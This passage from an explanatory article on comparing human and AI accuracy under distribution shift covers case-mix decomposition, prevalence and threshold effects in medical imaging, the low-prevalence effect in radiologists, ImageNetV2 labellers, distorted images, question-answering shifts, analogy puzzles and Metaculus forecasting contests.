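How much of the fall is attributed to the mix depends on which change is applied first. Changing the mix first moves the gap from +3.6 to −2.8, and the weaker performance on fractures then takes it to −4.0, so 6.4 points of the fall are attributed to the mix and 1.2 to performance. Changing performance first moves the gap from +3.6 to exactly 0, and the new mix then takes it to −4.0, so 4.0 points are attributed to the mix and 3.6 to performance.

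The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way around this in 1955, which amounts to averaging the two orders. For each type, the mix part multiplies the change in the type's share by the average of its old and new gaps. The within-type part multiplies the change in the type's gap by the average of its old and new shares. Here that gives

mix: −0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × (−6) = −5.2
within type: 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × 0 = −2.4

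About two thirds of the fall comes from the mix of cases, which a hospital could have predicted from its own patient records. Predicting the remaining 2.4 points would have required testing the model and the radiologists on fractures in the new hospital.

Kitagawa's method needs a short list of types, each present in both settings. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a version for data with many features, where some items in the new setting may have no counterpart in the old one. They train a classifier to guess which setting an item came from. Items that the classifier can't place confidently are common to both, and the method builds a shared population out of them by giving them more weight. It then goes from the old setting to the new one in three steps:

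1. from the old mix to the shared mix, with performance as it was in the old setting
2. from the old performance to the new, on the shared mix
3. from the shared mix to the new mix, with performance as it is in the new setting

In the example with fractures and nodules, the shared population is 36% fractures. The three steps change the gap by −3.8, −2.2 and −1.6 points. The mix accounts for 5.4 points of the fall (the first and third steps) and performance for 2.2 (the second), which is close to Kitagawa's split. Cai and colleagues note that the division between the first and third steps is somewhat arbitrary.

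Cai and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If accuracy fell mostly because Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, retraining on reweighted West Virginia data might help. If it fell mostly because people with the same characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states, the model would need data from Maryland. Cai and colleagues decompose one model's errors, but the same method would decompose the gap between human and model accuracy if each error were replaced with the difference between the human's and the model's correctness labels on the same question.

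Any such split depends on how the investigator defines the types. If the types are "fracture" and "nodule", a new scanner changes performance within both. If they are "fracture on the old scanner", "fracture on the new scanner" and so on, the new scanner changes the mix of types instead. The within-type part is also an average, so it may be zero even though the model got much worse for one group of patients and slightly better for a larger one. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that starts from the same two-part split and then searches for subgroups with large falls in performance. An expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum fall in advance.

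### Prevalence

Cases with a condition and cases without it are also two item types. The gap on the first type is the difference in sensitivity, and the gap on the second is the difference in specificity. If a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and a human has 75% and 92%, the model leads by 15 points on people who have the condition and trails by 12 points on people who don't. At a prevalence of π, the overall gap in points is 15π − 12(1 − π), or 27π − 12.

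| Prevalence | Model's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 83.5% | +1.5 |
| 44.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 |
| 10% | 81.0% | 90.3% | −9.3 |
| 1% | 80.1% | 91.8% | −11.7 |

As prevalence falls, the model's accuracy falls and the human's rises. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives the general rule that accuracy increases with prevalence if sensitivity is higher than specificity and decreases if sensitivity is lower. The table's range of prevalence is realistic. Researchers often fill half of a test set with diseased cases because a random sample would contain hardly any, while only about 0.3% of women in a breast screening programme have cancer.

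At such low prevalences, accuracy is probably not worth measuring. When 1% of people are ill, someone who calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate, which is higher than both the model and the human. Counting the cases found and the false alarms is more informative. Among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, the model finds 90 of the 100 who are ill and raises 1,980 false alarms. The human finds 75 and raises 792. For each additional case it finds, the model raises about 79 additional false alarms. That may be a good trade for a deadly cancer if a false alarm leads only to a second scan, and a terrible one for a mild condition if it leads to surgery.

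*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* argues that comparing accuracies measured at different prevalences is generally not meaningful. One alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 85.0% for the model and 83.5% for the human at any prevalence. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) includes it among the measures that allow comparisons between data sets. But balanced accuracy weights errors in a way that may not match the harm they do. At 1% prevalence, one missed case lowers it as much as 99 false alarms.

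Expected harm is the frequency of each kind of error in the new setting multiplied by the harm that error does, summed over all kinds of error. In this example, the model has the lower expected harm at 1% prevalence if a missed case does more than 79 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ranking can still change from one clinic to another, but only because the patients or the harm done by each kind of error differ.

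The table also assumes that the model keeps its threshold from the study, which would be a poor way to use it. A model whose probabilities are well calibrated in a test where half the patients are ill will overestimate the risk in a setting where 1% are. Multiplying the odds by 1/99 corrects this, so a score of 50% becomes 1% and a score of 90% becomes about 8%. A patient would need an uncorrected score above 99% to be more likely ill than not.

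Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of correcting models for a change in prevalence on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and MRI. They tested each model on a balanced set and then on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy changed by up to 18 points for the models as trained and by up to 41 points after the researchers corrected them for the new prevalence, probably because a corrected model can make use of the fact that most cases belong to one class. Averaged over the two-class tasks, the correction lowered expected cost by 25%. Thresholds tuned on the balanced sets did not transfer to the unbalanced ones. Few researchers seem to make the correction, since only one of 53 publications that had used the same data explicitly mentioned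 it.

This correction needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, but it assumes that ill people and healthy people each look the same in both places, which is often untrue. Patients at a specialist hospital tend to be more seriously ill than those at a screening centre, and their disease is easier to see. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point rise in prevalence. A move from 1% to 50% prevalence is therefore likely to change sensitivity or specificity as well as the weights in the average.

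### How small a change can reverse a lead

Often nobody knows which item types matter or how common they are in the new setting. Even then, the discordant counts (how many items only the humans got right, and how many only the model got right) are enough to calculate a lower limit on how much the mix of items must change before the gap can reverse.

In the running example, the human leads because only the human was right on 60 items and only the model on 40. Let the new setting make some items more common and others rarer, with no item's share rising or falling by more than a factor of G. The worst case for the human is that all 60 items become G times rarer and all 40 become G times more common. The model is then ahead if

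40 × G > 60 / G, so G² > 60 / 40 = 1.5

A factor of just over 1.22 is enough to reverse the lead. In general, a change in the mix can reverse a lead when G² exceeds the ratio of the larger discordant count to the smaller one. Below that limit, if each side gets the same items right as before, no change in the mix can reverse the lead.

The table applies this limit to several comparisons from earlier sections and to a version of the running example with ten times as many items.

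| Comparison | Discordant items | p | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 60 to 40 | 0.046 | 1.22 |
| Ten times as many items | 600 to 400 | below 0.001 | 1.22 |
| Human errs only where the model does | 20 to 0 | below 0.001 | No factor is enough |
| Singapore mammography study | 174 to 145 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Heart function on CT, second hospital | 38 to 10 | below 0.001 | 1.95 |
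| Clinical questions, with and without notes | 5 to 1 | 0.22 | 2.24 |

Testing more items gives stronger evidence of who is ahead on a given pool, but it doesn't make the lead more likely to survive a change in that pool. With 1,000 discordant items, a 60–40 split in the human's favor is overwhelming evidence that the human is ahead on this pool, yet a modest change in the mix of items could still reverse the lead. The five-to-one split on the clinical questions would survive a large change in the mix if it were real, but it comes from only six questions and may be due to chance.

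The limit is pessimistic, because no real hospital selects patients by whether the human or the model would diagnose them correctly. Patients differ in features such as age or type of injury, which are only loosely related to which of the two gets them right. For example, the 1,000 items in the running example might consist of 500 chest X-rays, on which only the human was right 42 times and only the model 12 times, and 500 limb X-rays, with counts of 18 and 28. The human then leads by 6 points on chest X-rays and trails by 2 on limb X-rays. The two would tie if chest X-rays fell from 50% to 25% of the total, a change by a factor of 2 rather than the limit's 1.22. Still, the share of chest X-rays in another department could easily be half that in the study.

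### When the ranking carries over but the threshold does not

A model can still tell ill patients from healthy ones as well as before and yet make many more errors, if its threshold no longer suits its scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones. A threshold of 1 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%. A new scanner makes every image slightly darker, which lowers every score by 1. The order of the patients hasn't changed, so the AUC stays at 0.92. But with the old threshold, sensitivity falls to 50% and specificity rises to 98%. On a test with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, accuracy drops from 84% to 74%. If radiologists are 80% accurate with either scanner, the model goes from 4 percentage points ahead of them to 6 behind.

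Lowering the threshold by 1 would restore the lead, but the hospital could mistake the cause of the problem. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in the images can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. Here, the average score has fallen, as it would if fewer patients were ill. If the hospital concluded that prevalence had fallen, it would raise the threshold, and the model would miss even more cases.

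Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) observed this pattern in real hospitals (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*). Using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they trained two image classifiers, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, and set a threshold for each finding. They then tested both classifiers on X-rays from other NIH patients, 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

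DenseNet-121's rankings held up well. Its average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings it shared with Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings in Hanoi. Its thresholds held up much worse, as the table of sensitivities shows.

| Classifier and finding | New site | Sensitivity at NIH | Sensitivity at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fluid in the lungs (oedema) | Stanford | 42.4% | 0.8% |
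| DenseNet-121, enlarged heart | Stanford | 40.9% | 13.6% |
| ViT-B/16, partly collapsed lung | Stanford | 49.5% | 70.0% |
| ViT-B/16, fibrosis | Hanoi | 20.2% | 44.7% |

A sensitivity of 0.8% means that DenseNet-121 detected oedema in one of the 121 Stanford X-rays that showed it, although it still ranked X-rays for oedema with an AUC of 0.83. The scores of patients with oedema must have dropped below the threshold, because the higher prevalence at Stanford (17%, against 2% at NIH) would not alone change sensitivity. One possible reason for the drop is the direction of the X-ray beam, which passed from front to back in 38% of the NIH images and in 84% of the Stanford images whose direction was recorded. Front-to-back images usually come from patients too ill to stand.

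The answer key changed too. Software had extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' written reports, while panels of radiologists labelled the other two sets. Chapagai and colleagues think that cleaner labels may explain the higher AUC in Hanoi. The study doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the images, so some of the changes in sensitivity may reflect different definitions of oedema.

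The researchers did not measure how often radiologists detected these findings, so the study cannot show the gap between their accuracy and the model's. But if a radiologist found the same share of oedema cases in both places, the gap on those cases would have shifted by about 42 points against the model. A comparison based on AUC would hardly have shown this shift. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample before using a model. For a hospital, this step could easily matter more than which model it buys.

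Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven model designs on each of four public X-ray collections, set each model's thresholds on its training collection, and tested the models on all four. F1 scores were markedly lower on the collections a model had not been trained on. Some of the drop may reflect a different share of ill patients, because F1 depends on prevalence. The images also clearly differed, since another model could identify almost perfectly which collection an X-ray came from.

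### People miss more when the condition is rare

Both human and model accuracy can change with the setting, although writers on distribution shift tend to treat human accuracy as a fixed benchmark. One of the best-documented causes of changes in human accuracy is prevalence, meaning how common the target cases are.

In a laboratory experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of the pictures, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists, airport security staff and drivers are susceptible to this prevalence effect, and that it is hard to reduce.

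Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of prevalence in a working hospital. They added 100 mammograms with invented patient names to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Half of these cases had cancer, but they were spread over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

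The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The table compares these figures with those of the model from the prevalence example, assuming that the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places.

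| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the laboratory | 88% | 73% | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Radiologists in the clinic | 70% | 80% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Model | 90% | 80% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

In the laboratory, with 50% prevalence, the model leads the radiologists by 4.5 points in accuracy. An investigator who adjusted only the prevalence, and kept the radiologists' laboratory sensitivity and specificity, would expect a lead of about 7 points in the clinic. The actual lead would be 0.2 points, because the radiologists become more reluctant to diagnose cancer, which improves their accuracy when nearly everyone is healthy. But the model's lead in sensitivity, the share of cancers found, would grow from 2 points to 20.

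The additional misses may occur because people become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one, which psychologists call a shift in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's criterion became much stricter at low prevalence, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from everything else did not change significantly. Professionals were not significantly less affected than novices.

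The shift in hospitals may be smaller than the average. Small studies reported more extreme shifts than large ones, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and radiologists rarely find out so quickly.

Caution alone doesn't seem to explain the mammography result either. Under the standard model of such decisions, which assumes bell curves of equal width, readers who became cautious enough to cut their false alarms from 27% to 20% would miss about 17% of the cancers, but these readers missed 30%. Some of the excess could be chance, since there were only 50 cancers. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that the two conditions differed in more than prevalence. Fourteen people read the cases in the clinic and six in the laboratory. Attention may also fade when there is rarely anything to find. *Low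 prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to this, based on a study of 60 members of the public who searched for targets with a prevalence of 10% or 50%.

The reason radiologists miss rare cancers matters when comparing them with a model. They may be more cautious than the model about reporting a finding, in which case a hospital can remove the difference by changing the rule for when either one reports. But if they miss rare cancers because their minds wander, the model has an advantage in the clinic that a laboratory test with 50% prevalence would not reveal.

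### Reading in a laboratory and in a clinic

Prevalence is one of many differences between a study and ordinary work. In a study, no patient depends on the answer, and readers may lack the patient's history. In an experiment reported in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), the radiology researcher David Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory after reading them in the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another there.

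If that holds generally, laboratory studies underestimate radiologists, and a model that ties with them there would trail them in a clinic. The smaller spread between readers also affects how many of them a model beats. If the standard deviation of readers' accuracies were 3 points instead of the 5 assumed earlier, a model 3 points ahead of the average reader would beat 84% of readers instead of 73%.

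In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), by contrast, ten expert readers each reread 200 of their own past cases, and their typical scores were higher in the test than in the clinic. This was apparently because they found more of the cancers, although the difference in sensitivity was not significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in earlier studies did better in the clinic because they had computer aids or additional images there but not in the laboratory.

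But their design favoured the test over the clinic. They aimed to give each reader a set with ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity at about 50%. Readers who had missed cancers partly through bad luck would find some of them on a second look in either setting. This is the same regression to the mean that affects filtered question sets. The mammograms in the study by Evans and colleagues don't have this problem, because nobody chose them based on how the radiologists had read them during the experiment.

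The direction of the laboratory effect therefore remains unsettled, and it probably depends on what readers have to do without in the laboratory, such as earlier mammograms of the same woman. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that access to earlier mammograms raises specificity and leaves sensitivity unchanged. In the study by Soh and colleagues, agreement between the test and the clinic was lowest when readers had no earlier images. If such images raised the human's specificity from 92% to 95% in the prevalence example, the model's deficit at 1% prevalence would grow from 11.7 to 14.7 points. A study that withholds them from the radiologists, to give both sides the same information, can compare skill fairly, but it doesn't show a hospital how the model would compare with its own staff.

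Time limits and stakes can have similar effects. In the earlier example of a time limit, people saw each image for only 80 milliseconds. On stakes, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain their result, since they would expect radiologists to try harder for what seemed to be real patients.

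## Evidence from image and question sets

Researchers can rarely vary one condition at a time in hospitals, but this is easier with photographs, texts and puzzles. They can give people and models an original test and a changed version, then compare how much each group's accuracy changes. In several well-known experiments of this kind, people's accuracy stayed about the same while that of the models of the time fell. Newer models have since caught up with people on some of these tests.

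### Two sets of photographs

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools, that researchers have used to rank image classifiers since 2009. Ten years later, researchers built a second test set, ImageNetV2, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Shankar and colleagues compared 72 models with five people, using 1,000 images from each set. They shuffled the two sets together, so the people labeled both under the same conditions.

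An untrained person does badly at classifying ImageNet photographs, partly because nobody knows all 1,000 classes. The five labellers therefore practised on other photographs from the set and wrote a guide to 431 of the classes. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example photographs per class. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each image and 36 hours on the whole task.

The researchers also replaced the answer key. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even if it shows several things. One photograph labelled "picket fence" has a groom and a gown in the foreground. Three of the labellers spent three months marking as right or wrong all 182,597 distinct answers that the 72 models had given on about 40,000 images. Of the original images, 18% had more than one right answer. With the new key, the models' accuracy on the original images rose by a median of 8.9 points.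 After the test, the labellers reviewed the human answers in the same way, mixed with model answers to reduce bias.

The table compares each labeller with the best model, FixRes, a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures. FixRes scored 95.5% on the original images and 89.6% on ImageNetV2.

| Labeller | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, V2 | Model's gap, original | Model's gap, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
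| A | 91.9% | 91.1% | +3.6 | −1.5 |
| B | 94.7% | 93.9% | +0.8 | −4.3 |
| C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.7 | −7.1 |
| D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.2 | −5.2 |
| E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −1.8 | −6.9 |
| Average | 95.2% | 94.6% | +0.3 | −5.0 |

No labeller's accuracy changed by more than a percentage point, while the model's fell by almost six. The model had been ahead of labellers A and B and the average of all five, but it fell behind them. It had already been slightly behind the other three labellers, and it fell far behind them.

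Shankar and colleagues report two McNemar tests. On the original images, the best labeller, E, was significantly ahead of the model (p = 0.037). On ImageNetV2, even B, the second weakest, was ahead (p = 0.0002). These p-values imply leads of roughly 0.2 to 3.4 points for E on the original images and 2 to 6.5 points for B on ImageNetV2.

Neither individual reversal is well supported on both image sets. If A's errors were unrelated to the model's, the interval for the model's 3.6-point lead over A would be about 1.5 to 5.7 points, but the interval for its deficit on ImageNetV2 would be −4.1 to +1.1, which includes zero. For B, the deficit is clear, but the model's earlier lead of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The evidence that the gaps changed is stronger than the evidence that the lead switched sides. Under the same assumption, the gap with A moved against the model by between 2 and 8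 points, and the other four labellers' results moved by similar amounts.

### Dogs and objects

The gap varies widely between kinds of photograph. In the table below, the figures for the 590 object classes are published averages. The other two rows are calculated from the published accuracies and the number of classes in each group, so they are approximate, especially for dogs.

| Images | Model, original | Labellers, original | Gap | Model, V2 | Labellers, V2 | Gap |
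|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (590 classes) | 95.0% | 98.4% | −3.4 | 89.1% | 97.9% | −8.8 |
| Animals and other organisms (410) | 96% | 91% | +6 | 90% | 90% | +0.5 |
| Dogs alone (118) | 92% | 81% | +11 | 86% | 81% | +5 |

On the original images, the model tied with the average labeller only because ImageNet has so many animals. It would have scored below all five labellers if those images had shown only objects, and about a point below their average if just the dogs had been left out.

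The mix of classes doesn't explain the reversal, because both samples had the same balance of classes. The gap moved against the model by about 5 points on both objects and organisms, so in terms of the decomposition in the previous section, the whole change is within types. A buyer who measured the gap separately for objects and organisms on the original set, then reweighted it for ImageNetV2, would have predicted no change.

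People and models also failed on different images. All five labellers missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects such as a cup or a nail. Only two images, both with dogs in them, were missed by every labeller and every model.

### Which people these were

All five labellers helped write the study. The researchers say it would have been hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images. Labellers A, B and C had seen the test images while building the answer key, although they stayed away from the data for six months before training began. D and E had never seen the images, and both did better than A and B. The key also follows distinctions the labellers worked out themselves, which probably favours them a little. But these advantages would have raised their scores on both sets, so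 they don't explain the five-point change between the two.

The labellers' long training matters more for applying the result. Claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet date from early 2015, when the best models were 3 to 9 points less accurate than these five people. Ordinary volunteers would have been easier to beat. The best model of 2020 would have beaten someone who scored 85% on both sets by 10.5 points on the original images and by 4.6 points on ImageNetV2, so the ranking would not have reversed. Shankar and colleagues leave open whether less trained people would be as consistent across the two sets as the five they tested.

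### Why the second set was harder

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues introduced the ImageNetV2 test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the source of much of the original set, and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions. When graded against the standard key, which accepts one label per image, a wide range of models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. Researchers disagree about what this drop means.

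Chance can't explain a fall of that size, since 10,000 images give an interval of about one point either way. The results also count against overfitting. Researchers had tuned models against the same ImageNet images for years, and if the high scores reflected familiarity with those images, the newest and most heavily tuned models should have gained least on the new ones. Instead they gained most. Across the models, each additional point on the original set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models failed to generalize to them. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

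Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explain how the images could have become harder by accident. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that a label fits an image. They used only about ten workers per image, so their estimates were noisy. Unlike the Flickr candidates, the original photographs had already passed a quality filter. A candidate that eight out of ten workers accepted was therefore more likely than an original image with the same score to be a mediocre image that had scored well by chance.

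The same thing happens with coins. Suppose one pile contains coins that always land heads and the other contains fair coins. Someone tosses every coin ten times and keeps the few fair ones that gave ten heads. The kept coins match the trick coins perfectly on the record, but they will average five heads in the next ten tosses. (This is regression to the mean, as with the filtered question sets described earlier.)

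A simple model can be used to estimate the size of the effect. Suppose selection frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β among the candidates, and α + 1 and β in the original set. If n workers are used for matching, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new set will look like the original, and the rest will look like the unfiltered candidates. With ten workers and both parameters equal to 2, about 29% of the new images would come from the unfiltered distribution. With 40 workers, about 9% would.

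Engstrom and colleagues then measured selection frequency again, with 40 workers per image. The original set averaged 85.2% and ImageNetV2 averaged 80.7%, although the first measurements had put the new set 2 points ahead. After correcting for the bias, they could explain most of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy, leaving about 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained.

Both groups accept that the new images are harder, but they disagree about whether a faithful copy of ImageNet would have exposed the same weakness. Engstrom and colleagues make the stronger case. If imperfect matching caused the same proportion of the drop in accuracy in Shankar and colleagues' data, the best model would have been only about 1.3 points behind the average labeller on a properly matched set, instead of 5.

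The result on one set still can't be assumed to hold on the other. The people in the study saw the same harder images, and their accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The online workers who rejected more of the labels were looking at grids of 48 pictures, whereas the trained labellers took their time over each image and had a key that accepted several answers. Images that seem doubtful at a glance can be easy to label on closer inspection, but they were evidently hard for the models. A small, unintended difference in how workers filtered the photographs was enough to change whether people or models were more accurate.

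### Noise, blur and other distortions

Distorted images are a harder test. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches and pictures with low contrast, noise or blur. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Earlier work had found people far more robust than models, but the best of the 52 models in this study beat people on most of the sets. The best models had usually learned from image collections much larger than ImageNet.

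Such large collections probably contain some blurred and noisy pictures, so these distortions may no longer be new to a model. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore used distortions meant to be rare even on the web, and still found that the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Most of the human advantage in accuracy on distorted images now seems to have gone. However, people had only a short time to view the images, which favors the models, as it did in Kang and colleagues' study.

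It isn't obvious how to say that one distortion is as severe as another. A blur setting of 10 and a contrast of 5% have no common unit. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use the drop in human accuracy as the unit. They convert each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and calculate

score = (mean log-odds on distorted images − mean log-odds on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

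Suppose people average 95% on undistorted pictures, which is 2.94 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A blur that lowers their accuracy to 80%, or 1.39 in log-odds, has a score of (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.6 = −2.6. Noise that also lowers their accuracy to 80% has the same score, even if the pictures look very different.

Xu and colleagues applied this to 65 combinations of distortion and strength from the 2021 data, with four people in each. The scores fell into four groups, from conditions much like undistorted images to conditions in which people were only guessing. Models typically beat people on the mildest group, but people often beat models when blur was strong enough to give them serious trouble. Strong reductions in contrast largely preserved the order seen at milder levels. The results therefore depend on the kind of distortion as well as its severity, even when severity is measured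 by its effect on people.

People's errors also remained more like other people's than like the models', as measured by error consistency, which an earlier section describes. Across the middle two groups, the models trained on images and text together made errors most like people's.

The scale is good for comparing errors at equal difficulty, but it would be a poor way to warn a buyer that a model may do worse in a new setting, because it measures a shift only by its effect on people's accuracy. The move from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 would hardly count as a shift, since the labellers' accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, even though the best model's fell by six. A hospital that checked a new scanner by asking whether its radiologists still found the images easy could miss a change that lowers a model's accuracy.

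### New texts and new alphabets

Question-answering tests gave similar results. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, John Miller, Karl Krauth and colleagues (2020) created four new test sets in the format of SQuAD, a test in which a reader answers questions about Wikipedia passages by picking out the words that contain the answer. On new Wikipedia passages, they found no sign that years of reusing the original test had inflated the models' scores. The average model's score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores on the same questions fell little or not at all.

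The study gives a human score for each set, which many comparisons of this kind lack. Without it, the drop on Amazon reviews could have meant that the reviews were too badly written for anyone to answer questions about them. But the study's models were trained on SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia, so product reviews were new to them, whereas present-day language models have been trained on all these kinds of text. The human advantage in the study is therefore best read as an advantage over narrowly trained systems.

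Researchers have also used letter-string analogies, changing the alphabet rather than the source of the items. In these puzzles, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" usually becomes "i j k m", because the last letter moves on by one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave these and several other kinds of puzzle to GPT-3 and to university students, and reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed the students in most settings.

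Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected that GPT-3 relied on having seen the ordinary alphabet, and letter puzzles based on it, many times. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave a new alphabet at the start of the puzzle. If the alphabet begins t, g, r, b, m, q, and "t g r b" changes to "t g r m", then "g r b m" should change to "g r b q". People did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all did much worse.

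Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, and that language models of the time did this badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, it could work out the positions of letters in the new alphabet and did about as well as people.

The two sides disagree about what GPT-4 lacked. The accuracies were enough for choosing between a person and GPT-4 on puzzles with strange alphabets, but predicting how the result will change in another setting depends on why GPT-4 failed. A code tool removes the difficulty everywhere if the trouble was counting, but if it was abstraction, GPT-4 would fail again whenever a puzzle was strange in some other way. Adding the tool also means testing the model and tool together, rather than the model alone. Models in 2026 routinely work through intermediate steps and run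 code, so the failures of 2024 are a poor guide to how they will perform.

### Forecasting in 2026

The answers to forecasting questions are harder to leak into training data, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are made. These questions also show how comparisons between current AI systems and strong human opponents depend on the choice of people and questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places. In another Metaculus comparison, on questions from the same summer, a team of professional forecasters finished very slightly ahead of a team of AI systems.

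Forecasts are probabilities, so marking them right or wrong discards most of what they contain. Metaculus compares two forecasters on a yes-or-no question with

score = 100 × ln(first forecaster's probability / second forecaster's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose a team of AI systems, or bots, gives an event an 80% chance and a team of professionals gives it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score +6.5. If it doesn't, their probabilities for the actual outcome were 20% and 25%, and the bots score −22.3. A correctness label would call the two teams equal in both cases. Overconfidence is expensive under this rule. A bot that gives 99% where the professionals give 90% loses 230 points if the event fails to happen, so one bad question can wipe out dozens of small gains.

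Metaculus has compared teams of professionals and bots in six seasons. The scores below are averages per question. The summer scores come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the rest come from *FutureEval spring results*. The last interval is calculated from the reported p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
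| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to +6.0 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 70% chance, the bots typically gave it about 57%, while a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 69.8%. The bots clearly improved over the year, but the summer result (p = 0.935) doesn't show that the two teams are equally good, because the interval includes a 6-point lead for either team.

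The design addresses several problems from earlier sections. In the spring, Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on questions that the professionals never saw, so any luck that helped a bot get picked couldn't also raise its score in the comparison. Bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. However, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots forecast separately in the final hour and a half, when they could use the latest news.

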